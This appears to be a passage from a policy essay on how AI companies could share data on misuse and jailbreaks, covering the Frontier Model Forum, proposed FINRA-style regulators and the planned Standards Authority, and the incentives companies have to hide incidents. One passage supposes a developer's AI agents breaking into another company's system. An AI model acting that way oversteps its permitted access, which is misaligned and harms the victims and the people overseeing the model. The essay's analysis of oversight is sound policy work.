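Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in those same six months. It received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one in ten appeals. Many wrongly banned people may never have appealed, though many of the accounts that didn't appeal were probably fake. If Anthropic had reported every ban to the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum, it would have had to send them 210,000 corrections in total.

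STIX lets a sender revoke a record but leaves recipients to decide how to respond. Another company that edits the record and passes it on must give its copy a new ID, so revoking the original does not revoke the copy. This is a good reason for the sample record to forbid resharing and to expire after a week.

Even accurate data can point to the victim of a stolen API key instead of the thief, especially when the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's, as a hacktivist's were in one of Anthropic's cases. Identity checks can fail in a similar way. The extortionist who attacked AI vendors also sent people to fake pages that relayed a real identity check, then kept the verified session after they passed.

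Someone could also plant an entry, for example by sending phishing requests through a key stolen from a rival, or a member could report a competitor's domain. Requiring two companies to confirm an entry helps only if each has its own evidence. If Google flags an account because OpenAI did, and OpenAI then counts Google's flag as confirmation, both flags rest on the same evidence. The sample record therefore includes the source of its confidence.

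Governments might try to add names too. Lantern's members promise not to accept direct contributions from officials and to disclose within 14 days any government attempt to influence the programme, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights. BSR recommended quality checks and looking into outside audits.

Missing context is harder to fix. The label "malware development" fits both a criminal and a tester whom a bank has hired to attack its systems, and the sender may not know which it has found. BSR warned that legal pressure could lead companies to act automatically on every signal, which would get users banned everywhere because of one company's guess. In sensitive cases, such as a child who abuses other children, Lantern limits who receives the signal, if possible to the one company concerned. AI providers could limit who receives names in the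 same way.

### Requests, shared indicators or a central log

Providers could organise the exchange in three ways.

| | Requests | Shared indicators | Central log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | One company asks another about a suspect | Companies send records to all members, who search their own logs | Every company sends its activity records to one database |
| Existing example | Intermarket Surveillance Group | Lantern | CAT |
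| What it can find | More about a known suspect | The same actor at companies that had no suspicion | Patterns that no company had noticed |
| What it misses | Anyone nobody suspects | Actors who change every indicator | Actors whose accounts nobody can link |
| Main danger | Slow answers | Mistakes that spread to every member | Theft or misuse of everyone's records |

A central log is the only one of these designs that could reveal a scheme in which every part looks innocent. But the CAT can do this because brokers hold a taxpayer number for most American customers, while AI providers often have nothing more reliable than an email address. Without a reliable way to link accounts, a log of everyone's prompts would collect an enormous amount of private conversation and still fail to connect accounts that people had deliberately kept separate. It would also miss customers with zero data retention.

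Providers would do better to share indicators first and then follow up with requests for information. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published the studio's web domains, a proxy address and the names of ten of its apps. It could send such details to every provider at once, use private matching to find which of them had billed the same payment card, and then ask only those companies what the studio had been doing.

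## Who would run a sharing system for AI

The technology for exchanging indicators and follow-up requests is fairly simple, but someone has to decide who may join, remove false entries and deal with companies that don't share what they find. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does some of this for its six members. In 2026 executives, officials and academics proposed more powerful bodies for AI, many modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Nearly all of these proposals are about testing models before release and leave open who would handle warnings about misuse.

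The operator could be a voluntary club like the FMF, a standards body that the industry sets up for itself, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under a government regulator, or a government agency.

| | Voluntary club | Industry standards body | SRO under a regulator | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | FMF | The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning | FINRA | SEC |
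| What it can compel | What members agreed to in a contract | The same, though it can also refuse a certificate | Records, reports and fines from every firm that the law requires to join | Records and reports from any firm the law covers |
| Who pays | Members | Members | The industry, through fees | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees set by law |
| Who oversees it | A board of members' representatives | Its own board | The regulator and the courts | Congress, the president and the courts |

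A company that dislikes a club's terms can leave or never join. *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists certification and market access among the ways a private body can punish members, so a standards body has a little more power. But a certificate matters only if someone requires it, such as a bank that refuses to buy uncertified models. Brokers can't leave FINRA and stay in business, so they have to follow its rules even if they dislike them.

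A government agency could cover resellers and cloud hosts that no industry group would admit as members, but constitutional limits on searches would apply when it demanded records of people's conversations.

### The plans of 2026

In April 2026, Thomas argued for a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Spending longer on safety delays a developer's models and loses it customers, so each developer has a reason to do less unless the rules bind them all. Thomas wanted Congress to create a supervising agency, recognise the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) as the SRO, and require large developers to join it.

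*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) added the details in July. Membership would extend to anyone with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. The SRO's examiners would audit developers and test models, including those a company uses only internally. Thomas does not propose pooling data on misuse. The closest provision is a committee of the companies' safety officers, who could alert the SRO's board to new risks. The plan also includes an antitrust exception for safety coordination, which would probably cover warnings between members.

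The idea became prominent on July 14, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Developers would submit their strongest models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. They would also work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities". These could include jailbreaks, but Hassabis does not say whether other developers would hear about them, and he does not mention incident reports or shared data on misuse.

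Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), it was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The SEC makes more sense for information sharing, since it has dealt with the exchanges' sharing arrangements for over 40 years, but the published account of the plan doesn't mention sharing.

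Two of the three leading developers had proposed giving more of the work to government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the US aviation regulator that could block model releases from its first day. OpenAI's June blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed, would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, and write state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law. SB 53 requires incident reports, so the blueprint would presumably require them nationwide.

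### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House drafted an executive order for a body with federal oversight, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

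OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on a standards body. Nine days later The Information reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In September they were still discussing possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had not approached all of them. As of early December they had apparently not announced a launch.

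The Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. It would also set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, a subject on which Hassabis and Thomas are less explicit. The published accounts don't specify who would receive the reports, how soon they would be due, or what would happen to a company that didn't file one.

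| Plan | Model testing | Incident reports | Misuse data shared between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Required before deployment, with audits | No specific duty; safety officers can alert the board | Not mentioned |
| Hassabis | Voluntary at first, then required | Not mentioned, apart from serious flaws found after release | Not mentioned |
| Treasury-backed body | Planned, but details undecided | Not mentioned in published accounts | Not mentioned in published accounts |
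| Standards Authority | Supports outside testers; may also test models itself | Would set rules for them | Not mentioned in published accounts |

The companies may expect the FMF to keep handling misuse. But if the Standards Authority takes over the companies' attention and money, the FMF could end up with less of both. 李 recounts that one person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating another organisation.

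### Why a company would keep a discovery to itself

Whoever runs it, a sharing system will depend on companies reporting things they would rather keep private. Suppose the system has six members, and any jailbreak one of them finds works on all six companies' models. Reporting a jailbreak costs the finder $50,000 in staff time and embarrassment, and saves each of the other five $20,000. The report saves $100,000 in total, twice what it costs, but the company that makes it bears the whole cost and gets none of the savings.

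If everyone reports everything, each member spends $500,000 a year and saves $1 million thanks to the other members' 50 reports. The threat of expulsion would therefore be enough to stop a member from withholding every report. But it would do little to stop a member from withholding two jailbreaks out of ten, because nobody else would know about those two.

But some companies are better at finding jailbreaks than others. Suppose one has a large testing team and finds 35 a year, while the other five companies find 5 each. The company with the large team now spends $1.75 million on its reports and saves only $500,000, so it loses $1.25 million by taking part, even though it contributes the most. Each of the others gains $850,000.

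The operator could fix this by paying for reports. If each member paid a fixed $600,000 a year and received $60,000 for every confirmed jailbreak it reported, the large company would be $250,000 better off and the others $550,000 each. Staff would have to reject duplicates and trivial finds. A club could arrange this by contract, but the fund would need $3.6 million a year, more than the FMF's total revenue.

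Paying companies to report incidents would not work when the company is at fault. A developer whose agents have broken into another company's system may face lawsuits, hostile questions and a delayed release, and no realistic payment would make up for that. The law should therefore require companies to report these incidents and penalize those that don't. If hiding an incident saves a company $20 million and auditors discover one hidden incident in ten, the fine has to exceed $200 million for hiding to cost more than it saves on average. If auditors discover half of them, a fine above $40 million is enough.

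*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of FINRA's enforcement division, said its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $200 million for a company with a turnover of about $6.7 billion.

Better audits may be easier to achieve than enormous fines. Examiners could compare the problems recorded in a company's internal files with those it reported. Thomas would also let the SRO license the safety officers who sign off on model evaluations. They could also sign an annual statement that their company had reported every required incident. An officer who could lose their licence, and with it their career, for signing a false statement has a stronger reason to refuse than a company has to avoid a fine it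 can afford.

Contracts can also make it harder to stop cooperating. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that developers commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. At present, evaluators get access one release at a time, if the company agrees. A sharing agreement could similarly require members to pay dues for the full term, even if they stopped sharing.

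If the operator also tests models, developers would have another reason not to report problems. Suppose OpenAI finds a jailbreak in its current model while the operator is deciding whether to certify the next one. Reporting it might delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In aviation, voluntary reports go to NASA instead of the regulator. An AI body could similarly keep warnings away from the staff who certify models, or leave them to a separate organisation such as the FMF. This is a good reason not to merge the FMF into a new regulator, as Thomas's first article in effect proposed.

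### Speed and expertise

Supporters of the FINRA model mainly argue that government is too slow and knows too little. Minor changes to FINRA's rules can take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay. The FMF's revenue would cover three engineers at that price. The law scholar Kevin Frazier agrees that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting AI risks or judging developers' safeguards (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

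CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because of that person's past work at Anthropic. Companies would hesitate to send their worst security problems to an office whose leadership changed that often.

Fast rule-making, however, matters less for sharing than for testing, because a new model can make a test useless within months, while a record of a phishing address needs the same few fields every year. Warnings do have to move fast, but an agency with enough staff could pass them on as quickly as a club could.

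Secrecy could slow an agency down more than its procedures would. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset, whereas examinations of AI models soon will. If an agency classified a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, most of the engineers who needed to fix it would not be allowed to read about it. Nguyen and colleagues want rules separating public, company-confidential and classified information to be in place before the first such discovery, because classification tends to spread when nobody has set limits.

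### Capture and weak enforcement

A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would use money from neutral sources to write the safety standards, and let the industry pay only for shared testing tools.

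Critics say FINRA is too lenient with the brokers who pay for it. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 deserved the label, according to Kahn. SLCG's industry profits from complaints against brokers, so its count may be too high, but zero is still suspiciously low.

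Thomas's main answer is a board on which independent members outnumber the industry's by two or three. New independent members would need majority support from both groups, while developers would elect the industry's members. Only the board could remove its members. The supervising agency could also enforce the rules itself if the SRO failed to. This seems better than the arrangements at the FMF or the Standards Authority, since neither has a supervisor. Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That may be true of testing, where a rival's delay is good for business. Rivalry is less likely to make developers want more incident reports, because a scandal at one company can lead to stricter rules for all.

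A sharing body captured by its members would probably still look respectable, because it would share information about plenty of jailbreaks. But its members would define "incident" so narrowly that they rarely had to report one. The companies that file incident reports therefore shouldn't have the final say over what counts as an incident, even if they run the rest of the system.

Two articles from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argue against leaving oversight entirely to an industry body. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations (SROs), but not as a replacement for public oversight. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Sharing jailbreaks between security teams seems narrow enough to fit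 the role Steele accepts, but deciding which incidents the public hears about does not.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about nearly the opposite problem, that a self-regulator gradually turns into a branch of the government. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the government to keep its power over the exchanges in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". But self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Courts also require government supervision of private bodies that exercise government power. More supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

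Cato proposes splitting the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. A body for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. Decisions to compel disclosure, punish a company or block a model would stay with an agency or take effect only after agency review.

Splitting the work makes sense for testing, because a virologist has little to contribute to a test of hacking skills. Splitting misuse data would be a mistake, because the same proxy network can carry requests about both malware and biological viruses. Two bodies with separate records would each see only part of the network's activity, just as US regulators saw only part of a trader's activity when shares and options had separate audit trails. Cato's constitutional worry is also weaker for sharing misuse data. A body that forwards warnings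 does not exclude anyone from the market, so it needs much less supervision than one that can stop a release.

### Companies left outside

Smaller developers fear that their largest competitors will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas answers such objections by arguing that developing a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs would keep few competitors out. This is a fair point about frontier companies, but a company that sets the threshold also decides who has to pay and who gets a vote. Thomas would therefore have the government supervisor set it.

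The Standards Authority has no supervisor to do this. It would set its own criteria for which models need evaluation, and 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round. Meta could then be a full member of the FMF without belonging to the body that writes the rules on incidents.

Membership in a sharing system should depend on whether a company gives others access to AI models, not on a threshold based on training. Leaving a small company out of model testing may do little harm if its models are weak, but leaving it out of sharing is worse because people banned by the large companies will go to providers that never received a warning. A host that offers someone else's open-weight model to a million customers has trained nothing, so it would not belong to Thomas's SRO, though the supervisor would set rules for it.

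Funding raises a related problem. Thomas would fund the SRO by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would spread the cost widely and make the SRO less dependent on any one developer. But many of these companies would be paying for a body in which they had no vote, much as brokers pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They would have good reason to ask for seats on whatever committee sets the sharing budget.

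Congress would have to pass a law before any SRO could force companies to join. Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. The government could also buy AI only from companies that followed the group's standards. The voluntary agreement could remove the antitrust doubts that have made FMF members cautious about discussing distillation. It would not by itself solve the problem of sharing conversations, which a different law governs.

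### Developers and hosts in other countries

An American law would not bind a Chinese developer or a host in Malaysia, even if it bound every American company. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* expresses doubt that China would heed an American standards body. Hassabis and Thomas would use access to the US market as leverage. Under Thomas's plan, American cloud hosts and resellers could offer a foreign company's closed model only if the SRO had certified it. Foreign developers, including Cohere, would have to obey the rules without a vote.

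The SRO could require a certified developer to name someone who receives warnings and answers them within a day. With an open-weight model, that duty should fall on the host, because the developer can't cut off anyone's access once the model is public. Thomas concedes that no scheme will stop a determined person from reaching a foreign model, and expects the rules to work better for businesses than for individuals. The rules would therefore have the least leverage over the people a sharing system is meant to catch, such as fraudsters, who are individuals willing to break rules.

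Other governments will want their own arrangements. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes competing efforts by the G7, the EU, the US and the United Nations. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and want to reserve seats for allied governments. Sharing information requires less trust than accepting another country's standards. Britain could accept an American body's warning about a hacker's server even if it didn't accept that body's opinion on whether a model is safe.

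AI has no equivalent of the IOSCO memorandum, under which securities regulators share information across borders, and most countries lack an authority that could compel a hosting company to disclose who rented a server. The United States could start with a few allies that have such an authority, but it would have to answer their requests too. A private association could not promise to do that, because it would have no power over non-members.

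Sharing with Chinese developers might have to begin with something smaller. If an American company discovers that one of DeepSeek's models will explain how to make a dangerous virus, it could tell DeepSeek about the flaw without revealing any customer's data. DeepSeek might then look for the same flaw in American models, so before telling DeepSeek, the company should fix its own models and warn the other American developers.
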